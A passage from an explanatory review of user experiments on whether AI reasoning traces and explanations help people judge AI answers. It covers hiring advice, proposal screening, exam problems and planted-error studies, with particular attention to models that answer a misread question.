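| Agreement with the model, all three known | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Fall in agreement | 11.5 points | 8.7 points | 9.0 points |
| Gain in accuracy from the third rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

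(The first fall differs slightly from the rows above it because of rounding.)

Once they had the third rating, people in every group overruled the model more often and made much better decisions. But the groups that saw reasoning reduced their reliance on the model only about three-quarters as much as the group that saw none, and their accuracy improved less. These differences between the groups were all statistically significant, although the difference in accuracy gains for brief reasoning was only barely so (p = 0.042).

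Reasoning raised agreement by about four points when people knew that the advice was incomplete, compared with one or two points when they didn't have the extra fact. Agreement in the first half was already close to 90% and had little room to rise, so this difference doesn't show that reasoning is more persuasive to people who know the advice is incomplete.

The length of the reasoning had no detectable effect on agreement. This surprised Chen, Gao and Liang, because earlier research on persuasion had generally found longer arguments more convincing. But they compared versions of roughly 60 and 175 words, both short enough to read in under a minute. A trace of several thousand words might have a different effect, if only because most people would stop reading.

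### Which of the extra agreements were mistakes

Agreeing with the model is often right, even for someone who has information the model lacks. If every combination of ratings is equally common and the constant is the invented one above, the third rating reverses the two-rating verdict for about a quarter of candidates. A person who made no mistakes would therefore still agree with the model about 75% of the time. A rise in agreement from 77% to 82% could in principle be harmless.

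The accuracy figures suggest that it wasn't, but they need care because each gain is the change in accuracy from the first half to the second. Chen, Gao and Liang say that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when relying on the model was sensible. A group that starts higher will show a smaller gain even if it ends with the same accuracy as the others.

The agreement figures limit how much of the shortfall this can explain. Every decision is either to hire or not, so each extra agreement makes one decision right or one decision wrong:

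change in accuracy = extra agreement with right advice − extra agreement with wrong advice

In the first half, extensive reasoning raised agreement by 2.0 points. Unless it also helped people reject bad advice, it raised accuracy by at most the same amount. But the extensive-reasoning group's accuracy gain from the third rating was 3.2 points smaller than that of the group without reasoning, so its final accuracy must have been at least 1.2 points lower. On the same assumption, at least 2.8 of the 4.4 points of extra agreement in the second half were agreement with wrong advice.

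This is a rough calculation. The 3.2-point difference has a standard error of about one point, judging from its p-value, so the 1.2 points could easily be noise. Still, most of the extra agreement seems to have been with recommendations that participants should have overruled, so the false acceptance rate probably went up. d′ can't be calculated from the published averages, so it's unclear whether discrimination also got worse.

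The effect is also small. Over 20 candidates, 4.4 points is slightly less than one extra agreement per person. That might matter to a company that screens thousands of applicants, but these people's decisions depended mostly on things other than the reasoning.

### Deciding before the reasoning appears

People are often advised to form their own view before seeing the AI's, and one of the forcing designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested worked this way. In the hiring experiment, everyone made a decision before seeing the advice. Because no group saw the advice straight away, the experiment can't show how much deciding first protected people, only that the reasoning still had some effect.

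That counts against the explanation that people over-rely on advice to save themselves the effort of deciding. These participants had already made the effort and had earned money for doing it well. Something in the model's reasoning led some of them to change a decision they had made with better information than the model had.

SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes another experiment, by Ruth Cohen and colleagues, which tracked people's confidence as well as their answers. Twenty-seven people answered visual puzzles three times: alone, after seeing an AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation of it. The explanation was either a written rationale or a heatmap of the parts of the image the model had weighted.

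| Stage | Right answers | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | – |
| AI's answer shown | 49.8% | Largely unchanged |
| Explanation added | 48.8% | Higher |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but not more confident. The explanation then increased their confidence, even though they had already answered twice, without making them more accurate. Having already answered may have kept the explanation from changing many answers, but 27 people are too few to say much about a one-point difference. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so some of the added confidence could have come from a third look at the puzzle.

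Making a decision before seeing the model's answer may help more when that answer is misframed than when it contains an ordinary mistake. People who work through a problem themselves have to settle what the problem is, so they will probably notice if the model has answered a different one. In the hiring task, people who decided first considered personality fit before they saw the model's argument, which was based on two ratings.

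But people often consult a model because they can't solve the problem themselves. The mathematicians who graded Aletheia's proofs could hardly have started by solving open Erdős problems. An easier approach would be to write down what a good answer has to take into account before reading any reasoning. A hiring manager could write "personality fit" and then look for it in the model's reasoning. None of these experiments tested this approach.

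### Being told about the omission

Chen, Gao and Liang told participants in the hiring experiment what the model lacked, so participants already knew about the mismatch and only had to act on it. Visible reasoning made them slightly less likely to do so.

The announcement also removed the main way reasoning could have helped. Both versions of the published example discuss education and experience but never mention personality fit. A manager who didn't know what information the model had could learn from this text that the model had left something out, but couldn't learn that from a spinner followed by "do not hire." The experiment could therefore detect a downside of showing reasoning, but not this benefit.

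A follow-up could leave half the participants unaware that the model lacks a key fact. If the people in that half who saw the reasoning overruled the model more often than those who saw only its verdict, that would be evidence that reasoning exposes the gap. If they overruled it less often, the case that reasoning persuades people would be much stronger than it is now.

The task was artificial in other ways too. Real hiring has no formula behind it, and a personality rating from 1 to 5 is easier to weigh than an uneasy feeling after an interview. About 60% of the participants had some hiring experience, but they had no stake in the imaginary company. Chen, Gao and Liang think that experts in a real setting might trust their own knowledge more, or might be more easily impressed by reasoning that uses the vocabulary of their field.

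### Evaluators at MIT Solve

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied people judging real proposals. MIT Solve runs yearly competitions that fund projects with a social purpose. For its 2024 health equity challenge, 228 screeners made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 submissions should advance.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier account of the experiment, describe the set-up in more detail. They counted 72 of the screeners as experts, because these people worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it. The other 156 came from its wider community. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each submission and listed the criteria that a failed one had not met. Each screener worked under two of three conditions:

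- no AI
- the recommendation alone, which the researchers call "black box" advice
- the recommendation with a written rationale (a post hoc explanation), which they call "narrative" advice

Screeners with AI advice were 19 percentage points more likely to side with the AI than screeners without it. This difference mostly reflects the recommendation itself, not the explanations. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the research, agreement was about 54% without AI advice and roughly 75% with it, whether or not the advice included an explanation.

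The rationale had an effect in a narrower set of cases. When the AI failed a submission on subjective criteria, which call for opinion or intuition, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often if they also saw a rationale. The rationale had no significant effect on objective criteria, which concern measurable facts. Experts and other screeners responded similarly.

This fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification. A screener can look up a factual claim in the application, and a rationale can even help by pointing to what needs checking. But the screener can't look up whether an idea is promising enough. They can only weigh the AI's opinion, which comes with a fluent argument for it, against their own.

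Clicks recorded on the screening site offer some support. When the AI failed a submission on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had a rationale to read. But the clicks don't establish whether closer reading led screeners to doubt the AI or whether they already disagreed and clicked around for evidence.

The researchers judged the quality of the decisions against those of an expert panel. According to their 2025 conference abstract, both kinds of AI advice led to better decisions than no AI, but adding rationales brought no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, covers a newer version of the paper, in which recommendations alone improved decisions compared with no AI, but recommendations with rationales did not. In both accounts, rationales made people comply more without making their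 decisions better than with the recommendation alone.

In the newer version, the rationales did harm because screeners who saw them rejected substantially more submissions that the panel would have advanced. According to Okoone's summary, these screeners also advanced fewer submissions that the panel would have rejected. The rationales seem to have made screeners stricter with good and bad submissions alike.

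MIT Solve has since used AI in its own screening. In *Did AI Get It Right?*, the organization says it will keep guarding against wrongly failed submissions and isn't ready to use AI-written rationales in its feedback to applicants.

The screening experiment is more realistic than the hiring one, but it is less like a misframed answer. GPT-4 may have wrongly rejected some submissions because it applied a stricter standard than MIT Solve intended for a first round, where a submission needed only to meet a minimum level of quality. It may have judged others poorly by the right standard. The published results don't separate these two causes, and the panel's verdicts on subjective criteria are opinions. The hiring experiment avoids both problems because its researchers wrote the rule and removed a known part of it.

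## Exam answers judged with and without the model's reasoning

Unlike participants in the hiring experiment, who knew in advance what the model had missed, someone who gives a chatbot an exam question has to decide whether to believe the answer from what the chatbot shows. Two experiments from May 2026 compared answers shown alone with answers accompanied by a full reasoning trace or a summary of it.

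### Entrance-exam problems in five displays

Palod and colleagues used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from JEE Advanced, an Indian engineering entrance exam. They wanted readers who could follow an explanation but couldn't solve the problem, since people who can solve it don't need the explanation. They recruited high school graduates online, 25 for each display, and gave each person eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

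One group saw only the answer. The others also saw one of four texts:

- R1's full reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace, in under 250 words
- a one-sided post hoc explanation, which argued that the answer was correct
- a two-sided post hoc explanation, which gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might not

One problem is to find the integral of x² cos x ÷ (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. R1's trace starts with a copy of the question and a known trick, which removes the exponential by adding the integral to its mirror image. After some doubts about whether the trick always works, R1 derives it again and reaches the correct answer, π²/4 − 2. The summary includes the integral and the trick but not the doubts.

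| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Acceptance bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

Palod and colleagues report the two acceptance rates. The values of d′ and acceptance bias follow from those rates by the formulas given earlier.

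### "Persuasive but not informative"

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and post hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative" because people who see them accept more answers, whether or not the answers are correct. In their view, only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

The figures for traces don't fit this conclusion. People who saw the trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. If the trace had only made people more willing to accept answers, leaving d′ at 0.16, they would have accepted about 70% of the wrong answers instead of 54%. d′ was slightly higher with the trace than with the two-sided explanation, and overall accuracy was 60.4% with both.

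The "persuasive" half of the conclusion has stronger support. Acceptance bias roughly doubled when people saw the trace, and they accepted 64.5% of all answers, compared with 57.3% when they saw only the answer. But a display can make people both more willing to accept answers and better at judging them.

Palod and colleagues also write that traces and post hoc explanations significantly increased false trust. Yet the false trust ratio was highest when participants saw only the answer, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% for the trace and 43.9% for the one-sided explanation. In a footnote, they attribute the high figure to participants' limited knowledge of the subject. But all five groups came from the same pool, so limited knowledge can't easily explain why one group did worse than the others.

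The one-sided explanation supports their view most strongly, since it had the highest false acceptance rate. But that rate was only four points higher than with the answer alone, while acceptance of right answers rose by 14 points.

All of these comparisons are uncertain, and Palod and colleagues report no significance tests. Each display produced only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. If those judgments were independent, the trace could plausibly have raised or lowered the false acceptance rate by as much as 14 points. The 0.42 increase in d′ (standard error about 0.26) and the two-sided explanation's seven-point reduction in false acceptances (standard error about seven points) could also be due to chance. The firmest result is that people accepted more right answers when they saw the trace, but that difference is only a little over twice its standard error.

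The true uncertainty is probably larger, because everyone judged the same four problems plus four drawn at random. Two of the four shared problems had wrong answers, so each accounted for about a quarter of the wrong-answer judgments for every display. If R1's trace was visibly muddled on just one of them, that could have noticeably lowered the trace's false acceptance rate.

Participants also said how familiar they were with each problem. Among those who couldn't solve it, 47% of verdicts were correct with the answer alone and 59% with the trace. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, 80% were correct with the answer alone and 64% with the trace. These results don't fit the idea that traces mainly mislead people who can't check them, but the subgroups are small, so the pattern needs to be replicated.

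Other research gives more support to the persuasion hypothesis. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including wrong ones, although inconsistencies in an explanation could reduce reliance on the wrong ones. It studied the explanations that models include in their replies by default, which are more like the one-sided explanation than a trace.

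### Readers who found the trace helpful

The best evidence for Palod and colleagues' view comes from asking participants, after each verdict, whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. When participants said it had helped, they had accepted 86.7% of the answers, but only 55.8% of their verdicts were correct. The counts can be calculated from the published percentages.

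| Participant's view of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 |
| Not helpful | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 |

When the trace seemed helpful, people accepted 84% of the wrong answers, and d′ was only about 0.2. This would make misframed answers hard to detect, since their traces can be clear and valid throughout.

However, people have some reason to rate an answer's reasoning as helpful or unhelpful to match the decision they have just made, so the high acceptance rate may be a cause of the helpfulness rating instead of a result of it. The overall false acceptance rate was also the same with and without the trace. If helpful-looking traces did persuade people to accept wrong answers, unhelpful-looking ones must have led about as many people to reject them.

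Participants found the trace unhelpful for 49 of the 100 wrong answers but only 38 of the 100 right ones, so their dissatisfaction may have been a slight hint that an answer was wrong. By the same kind of calculation, they found the one-sided explanations helpful for 84 of 100 right answers and 82 of 100 wrong ones, so those ratings gave almost no hint.

Participants also rated the one-sided explanations the most helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, and the traces the least helpful. But a different model had written the one-sided explanations from only the question and the answer. People's sense that they understand how a model reached its answer is evidently a poor guide to whether they do.

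The traces may have scored badly because they are tiring to read. In the user studies reported in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), R1's traces required more mental effort and caused more frustration than summaries or post hoc explanations.

### Arguments for and against an answer

People who saw the two-sided explanation accepted the fewest wrong answers, and their acceptance bias was about the same as with the answer alone. Compared with the trace, the two-sided explanation led people to accept about seven fewer wrong answers per hundred, but also to reject about seven more right ones. The total number of mistakes was almost the same. The better display therefore depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and how often the model is wrong.

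The objections in the two-sided explanation determine whether it would expose a misframed answer. For the integral, almost all of them are about possible slips in the working, such as a sign error or a forgotten factor of one half. None is about whether the integral in the working matches the one in the question. The prompt asked only for reasons the answer might be incorrect. A designer could also ask for other ways to read the question, but Palod and colleagues didn't try this.

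Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested the critical half of this remedy over a longer session. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they chose an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their choice. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

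Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. Srinivasan and Thomason then had the AI give one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. Showing these reasons only to people whose trust was above 8 reduced their overreliance by 10% to 23% and improved their accuracy by 8% to 20%.

Showing the reasons every time helped less. On science questions with an overconfident AI, highly trusting people did worse when warnings always appeared than when there were none. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people stop reading warnings closely if they always appear. Palod and colleagues' participants saw only eight two-sided explanations, which may be too few for their effect to wear off.

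Reserving warnings for trusting users is harder outside an experiment. Srinivasan and Thomason couldn't accurately estimate trust from people's behaviour, so a product would probably have to keep asking users how much they trust the AI. A simpler measure, making highly trusting people wait ten seconds before they could accept the AI's advice, also reduced overreliance on the science questions.

### Law-school questions in a chat window

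Fernandes and colleagues had 559 people answer ten LSAT-style logic questions with access to a chatbot. Participants had to consult it at least once per question and could ask it anything else they liked. The researchers chose questions on which both models in the study scored five out of ten, so someone who copied every answer would also score five.

| Measure | Answer only | Reasoning summary | Full trace |
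|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 189 | 183 |
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b |
| Questions answered correctly | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' estimate of their score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The comparison between the answer alone and the summary is cleaner, because both groups used GPT-5. Summaries raised trust but not scores. This null result is much more precise than any result in the entrance-exam experiment, as the summary's effect on scores plausibly lies between about 0.4 of a question worse and 0.2 better. It also matters more in practice, because most users of commercial products see summaries.

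Fernandes and colleagues don't report the scores separately for questions the model got right and wrong, so the summary might have led people to accept more right answers and also more wrong ones, with opposite effects on the scores. Bansal and colleagues found this pattern in their LSAT experiment. A higher trust rating also doesn't show that people accepted more wrong answers.

The full-trace group scored significantly lower than the other two, the opposite of what Fernandes and colleagues had predicted in their registered plan. This group used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, because GPT-5 doesn't reveal its full traces. The two models were matched on total score, but their writing may still have differed in how clear or convincing it was. Participants in this group also had to click a button after the trace to see the final answer, and could continue without clicking it. The lower scores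 could come from the length of the trace, the change of model, the button or some combination.

Participants' accounts suggest that they used the reasoning in very different ways. In the full-trace group, 35% mainly took their answers from the AI, compared with 27.5% in the summary group. Only 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group worked out their own answer and compared it with the AI's, which made them the most likely to notice a misframed answer. About 10% of the full-trace group found the trace a burden, and one person asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

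The researchers offered everyone a bonus for correctly estimating how many answers they got right, but not for getting answers right. Participants therefore had more financial reason to think about their score than to improve it. Vasconcelos and colleagues' cost-benefit model would predict less checking here than when each right answer earns money.

An experiment that did pay for right answers had a very different result. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave ten LSAT questions to 80 university students in four groups of 20. The AI's answers came from GPT-5, and six of the ten were right.

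| Display | Agreed with right AI answers | Chose the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by GPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

GPT-5's explanations helped people both when its answer was right and when it was wrong, so they seem to have improved judgment instead of merely increasing trust. The students were the only group to score higher than the AI's 60%. Still, they failed to correct more than half of its mistakes, and the evidence on wrong answers comes from just four questions.

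The benefit did not extend to visual puzzles. In a separate experiment with these puzzles, people who saw a language model's explanation chose the right answer only 16.2% of the time when the AI was wrong. This was the lowest figure for any display, but the differences between displays weren't statistically significant. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal questions better because readers can compare the argument directly with the text. They changed the models and explanations as well as the task, so they can't isolate the reason.

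### Misframed answers among the wrong ones

Neither Palod and colleagues nor Fernandes and colleagues separated answers to the wrong question from other wrong answers. Some of the models' mistakes may have come from misreading a question, but the published results don't show which ones.

An LSAT question that Fernandes and colleagues use as an example shows how a model could answer the wrong question. Test takers must choose which of five statements is most nearly parallel to Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common. One option, that jumbo shrimp may not be very big, plays on a misleading name in the same way. Another is that good people may not have good sense. A model that looked for the statement closest in subject would pick the one about good sense, and so answer a different question. An attentive reader would notice the substitution if the model's reasoning included "both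 statements are about sense", but not if the model gave only the answer "5".

The average acceptance rate for all wrong answers can hide a change in the rate for misframed ones. In an invented example, 20 of 100 wrong answers are misframed. Showing the trace raises acceptance of those from 54% to 74% and lowers acceptance of the other 80 from 54% to 49%, so the overall rate stays at 54%. The entrance-exam results are compatible with this pattern, with the reverse, and with no effect on either kind.

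Exams may not produce many answers to the wrong question. Examiners try to word questions precisely, and a model that misreads a multiple-choice question may detect that its result isn't among the options. The questions people ask chatbots rarely have either safeguard.

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) comes a little closer to testing misframed answers. It asked 50 people to find errors in model reasoning presented in six formats. Some errors were miscalculations and others were false premises, including assumptions that contradicted the problem, as a misframed answer might. People identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time in plain step-by-step reasoning, but only 57.1% of the time when the model laid out a plan and then carried it out, which was the most popular format, preferred by 26% of participants. However, the reasoning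 averaged only about four steps, far shorter than a typical R1 trace, and the published results combine the two kinds of error.

A direct test would need about 375 independent judgments of misframed answers for each display to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false acceptances from 54% to 64%. That is nearly four times as many as Palod and colleagues collected for wrong answers of every kind. An easier first step would be to label the wrong answers in their study in which R1 had misread the question. If either of the two wrong answers that every participant judged was misframed, the study would already have about 25 verdicts on it for each display.

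## Explanations with planted errors

When nobody has labelled which natural mistakes come from misframing the question, researchers can plant faults themselves. They damage a sound explanation in a known way and ask people whether anything is wrong with it. A misframed answer usually resembles an explanation with an omission, because it is coherent but lacks a condition or a meaning that the reader would have to supply. If people notice omissions less often than false or contradictory statements, misframed answers should be among the hardest to catch.

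### Gaps, contradictions and inventions

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 online workers one moral scenario each. It consisted of a picture, a short description, an AI model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers began with sound explanations and damaged them in three ways:

- **Omission:** they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the join.
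- **Contradiction:** they reversed a sentence so that it clashed with the rest.
- **Fabrication:** they added a plausible detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the text.

Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

| Explanation | Participants reporting an error | d′ | Agreement | Trust |
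|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Fabrication | 66.3% | 1.44 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

(The d′ values follow from the error reports and compare each kind of faulty explanation with the sound ones.)

People were about half as good at spotting omissions as at spotting the other faults. Omissions also had small but statistically significant effects on the ratings. They lowered agreement by 0.2 points and trust by 0.4, compared with 0.7 and 0.9 for contradictions.

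That small effect came entirely from cases where the model's verdict matched the usual human judgment. In those cases, omissions lowered agreement from 5.86 to 5.15 and trust from 4.45 to 3.72. When the verdict was wrong, agreement was 2.54 with a sound explanation and 2.81 with an omission, and trust was the same with both. Each figure comes from only about 100 people, so the small rise in agreement is probably due to chance. There is no sign that omitting a key step made people warier of a wrong verdict. Ratings of wrong verdicts had less room to fall, but fabrications still lowered agreement to 2.07 and trust to 1.43.

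People who missed a fault rated the explanation almost as highly as a sound one. In 27.5% of omission cases, a participant missed the gap and gave a rating of 5 or more for agreement or trust. The figure was 14.5% for contradictions and 13% for fabrications. (An appendix to the paper gives 35% to 42% for omissions, which is inconsistent with 27.5%, but the rate for omissions is much higher than the others either way.) These figures don't establish whether people agreed because they saw no error or missed the error because they already agreed.

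Participants could judge the verdicts by their own moral sense, and they mostly disagreed with the wrong ones. Few people have a similar intuition about whether the chance of getting some number of heads should be 81% or 50%.

These omissions are also only loosely comparable to misframed answers. A deleted step leaves a gap in the argument, though Park and colleagues concede that some readers may have thought the step too obvious to mention. The coin calculation has no missing step, so the reader has to go back to the original question to find the error. That could make misframed answers harder to catch than these omissions, or easier if the question is short and the reader thinks to check it.

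Telling readers which fault to look for might help them notice it. Rogers and Norton's listeners noticed far more dodges when told to check relevance. Park and colleagues tried something similar, but only with an AI judge. The judge flagged 31% of omissions when asked the same general question as the human participants, and 79% when given definitions of the three faults, while its false alarms on sound explanations stayed at 20%. When told specifically to look for a missing premise, it flagged 90%, but its false alarms rose to 50%. Its d′ was 0.35 with the general question, 1.65 with the definitions and 1.28 with the specific instruction. A checklist that includes "answers a different question" might therefore work better than either a general request or an instruction to look for that fault alone.

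### How sure the explanation sounds

Park and colleagues also varied the tone by swapping words such as "might" for words such as "clearly". Participants reported errors in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Agreement and trust hardly changed.

The researchers conclude that a confident tone makes people scrutinize explanations less. But these percentages must include sound explanations as well as faulty ones, because the average for faulty explanations alone was higher, at about 58%. Part of the drop could therefore reflect fewer false alarms. If so, confident wording made people less inclined to report errors at all, without necessarily making them worse at telling faulty explanations from sound ones. The researchers do report that tone mattered most for omissions.

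In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) made the model's confidence more obvious. Their 68 participants each asked a chatbot six factual questions and read a short rationale with each answer. Some rationales ended with a sentence expressing certainty, some with one expressing doubt, and some with neither. Participants accepted 96% of answers when the rationale expressed certainty, 91% when it expressed neither, and 84% when it expressed doubt. Trust changed in the same direction. An explicit statement is harder to overlook than a few adverbs, which may be why expressed confidence affected trust here but not in the moral scenarios.

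Half of the rationales contained a planted flaw, and people accepted 86% of the answers that came with them, compared with 94% when the rationale was sound. Accepting an answer after a flawed rationale isn't necessarily overreliance, because the answer can still be right. In the published example, the chatbot correctly answers that Miami isn't on the American West Coast, after a rationale that places the city in California. Everyone in the experiment had access to a rationale, so there is no comparison with answers given without one. And with 68 people split between three ways of presenting the rationale, the experiment could easily have been too small to detect a difference between them.

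One participant wrote that seeing the reasoning confirmed that the model "was thinking about the question wrong and missing things". For that participant, at least, the reasoning exposed something like a misreading of the question.

Statements of certainty are a particular problem when an AI answers the wrong question, because they can be accurate about the calculation. The arithmetic behind 26/32 is beyond doubt, but a reader who sees "I am certain of this calculation" may assume that the certainty also applies to how the AI interpreted the question.

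### Contradictions and sources as warning signs

An experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* tested whether explanations and links to sources make readers more cautious. Each of its 308 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI assistant, which was right half the time. The assistant's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

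| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d′ | Acceptance bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

(The last two columns follow from the agreement rates. d′ starts below zero because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible.)

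Explanations mostly made people more willing to agree, and the small rise in d′ could easily be due to chance. Sources raised d′ by about half a unit without making people more willing to agree overall, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one case, the answer was "yes" to whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put only about half the population in Brazil. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. The researchers hadn't planted these contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways too.

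Neither warning sign helps much when a model solves the wrong problem consistently. Once a model has changed the coin question to "at least two heads", the rest of its answer is internally consistent. Some answers to the wrong question do contradict themselves, such as the beam replies that stated a flaw and then solved a corrected problem, but many don't.

Sources help people check facts about the world. In a preliminary study with 16 people, ChatGPT answered a question about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board, but assumed the wrong board size. One participant accepted the answer, then checked the sources and corrected it. Anyone can look up the size of a Go board, but no reference work records what a particular person meant by a question. A paper that defines "complete" in the strong sense would even seem to confirm the wrong answer to Erdős problem 348.

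### Displays that make steps easier to check

A better layout can help people find faulty steps. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 students ten AI-written solutions to school mathematics problems. Nine of the solutions contained a planted error, each of a different type. One group read the reasoning as plain text. The others used interactive displays that showed the same reasoning as highlighted steps, lines of simple code or a graph with arrows between quantities.

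| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The rise from 73.5% to 85.6% is less impressive than it looks. Someone who rejected all ten solutions unread would have scored 90%, more than any group. Each student also saw only one correct solution, so the overall score can't separate better judgment from greater suspicion. The second column is more convincing, because general suspicion doesn't tell anyone which step is wrong. (The paper gives the same overall test statistic for judgments, faulty steps and time, which is almost certainly a copying error. The separate comparisons with plain text have different values and still favour the interactive displays on the first two measures.)

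The implications for misframed answers are less clear, mainly because the students were looking for a bad step, and a misframed answer may not have one. One of the nine error types was a missing step, but the differences between displays weren't significant for any single type.

One of the problems describes a bathroom with 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length, and asks for the square footage. The room is 5 feet by 10 feet, so the answer is 50 square feet. Suppose a model counted the tiles and answered 200. A graph of its reasoning would show the correct tile counts, multiplied correctly. The reader would notice the mistake only by comparing the last box with the words "square footage".

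The interactive displays may make this comparison easier. They keep the problem and a short summary of its key quantities to the left of the solution, whereas the plain version puts the problem above the text. But Zhou and colleagues didn't test the side-by-side layout on its own. The summary also describes the problem rather than the model's interpretation of it, so it might not reveal a misreading.

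### Putting the model's reading beside the question

No experiment here directly tests whether people catch a misreading more often when a display shows the model's interpretation beside their question. Some tools already have most of the parts of such a display. *SQLucid* (2024) describes a database tool that shows the user's question in one panel and, in another, a plain-language explanation of the query a model wrote from it. Users can edit the explanation to correct the query. But *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025), a study of people who can read such queries, still lists whether users catch a "quietly wrong query" as its main open question.

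In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) built a display that sorts a long reasoning trace into phases. In the first phase, "Problem Definition", the model restates the task. The original question stays available in a drawer below. In a test with 18 people, the display helped them understand the model's reasoning with less effort than the raw text did. The researchers didn't test whether it helped anyone catch a misreading. It might not always help with that, because another AI model writes the summary of each phase. In a published example about a girl saving for a wallet, the summary of the first phase lists the money she has and will receive, but not what the question asks.

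Some people would look for the model's interpretation of the question anyway. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), some participants said they started with the model's plan, and others with its key assumptions. One looked for errors in the repetitive parts, and several complained that the traces were too long.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers more encouraging evidence. It describes a display that lets people hover over a figure in a chatbot's answer to see how the chatbot calculated it. For a claim that 31.3% of users abandoned their purchases, the display might show that the chatbot counted only mobile visitors in South Africa. A manager who had asked about all mobile visitors could see the extra restriction without reading any code.

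In an experiment, 90 people rated wrong claims as less accurate with this display than with computer code or no explanation. In a separate experiment, where every claim was right, people rated the claims as more accurate with the display than with no explanation. These results would be expected if the display helped people tell right claims from wrong ones, but the two experiments had different set-ups and measured ratings, not decisions to accept an answer.

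In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) came closer to planting misframed answers. They asked 180 people to make everyday choices, such as buying a smart lock that had to be installed within a week. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. The facts in the recommendations were accurate, so people could find the fault only by comparing the answer with the request. In a pilot, only six of 21 people noticed the broken requirement. In the main experiment, 143 of the 180 said they always or often compared options and checked details when working with AI.

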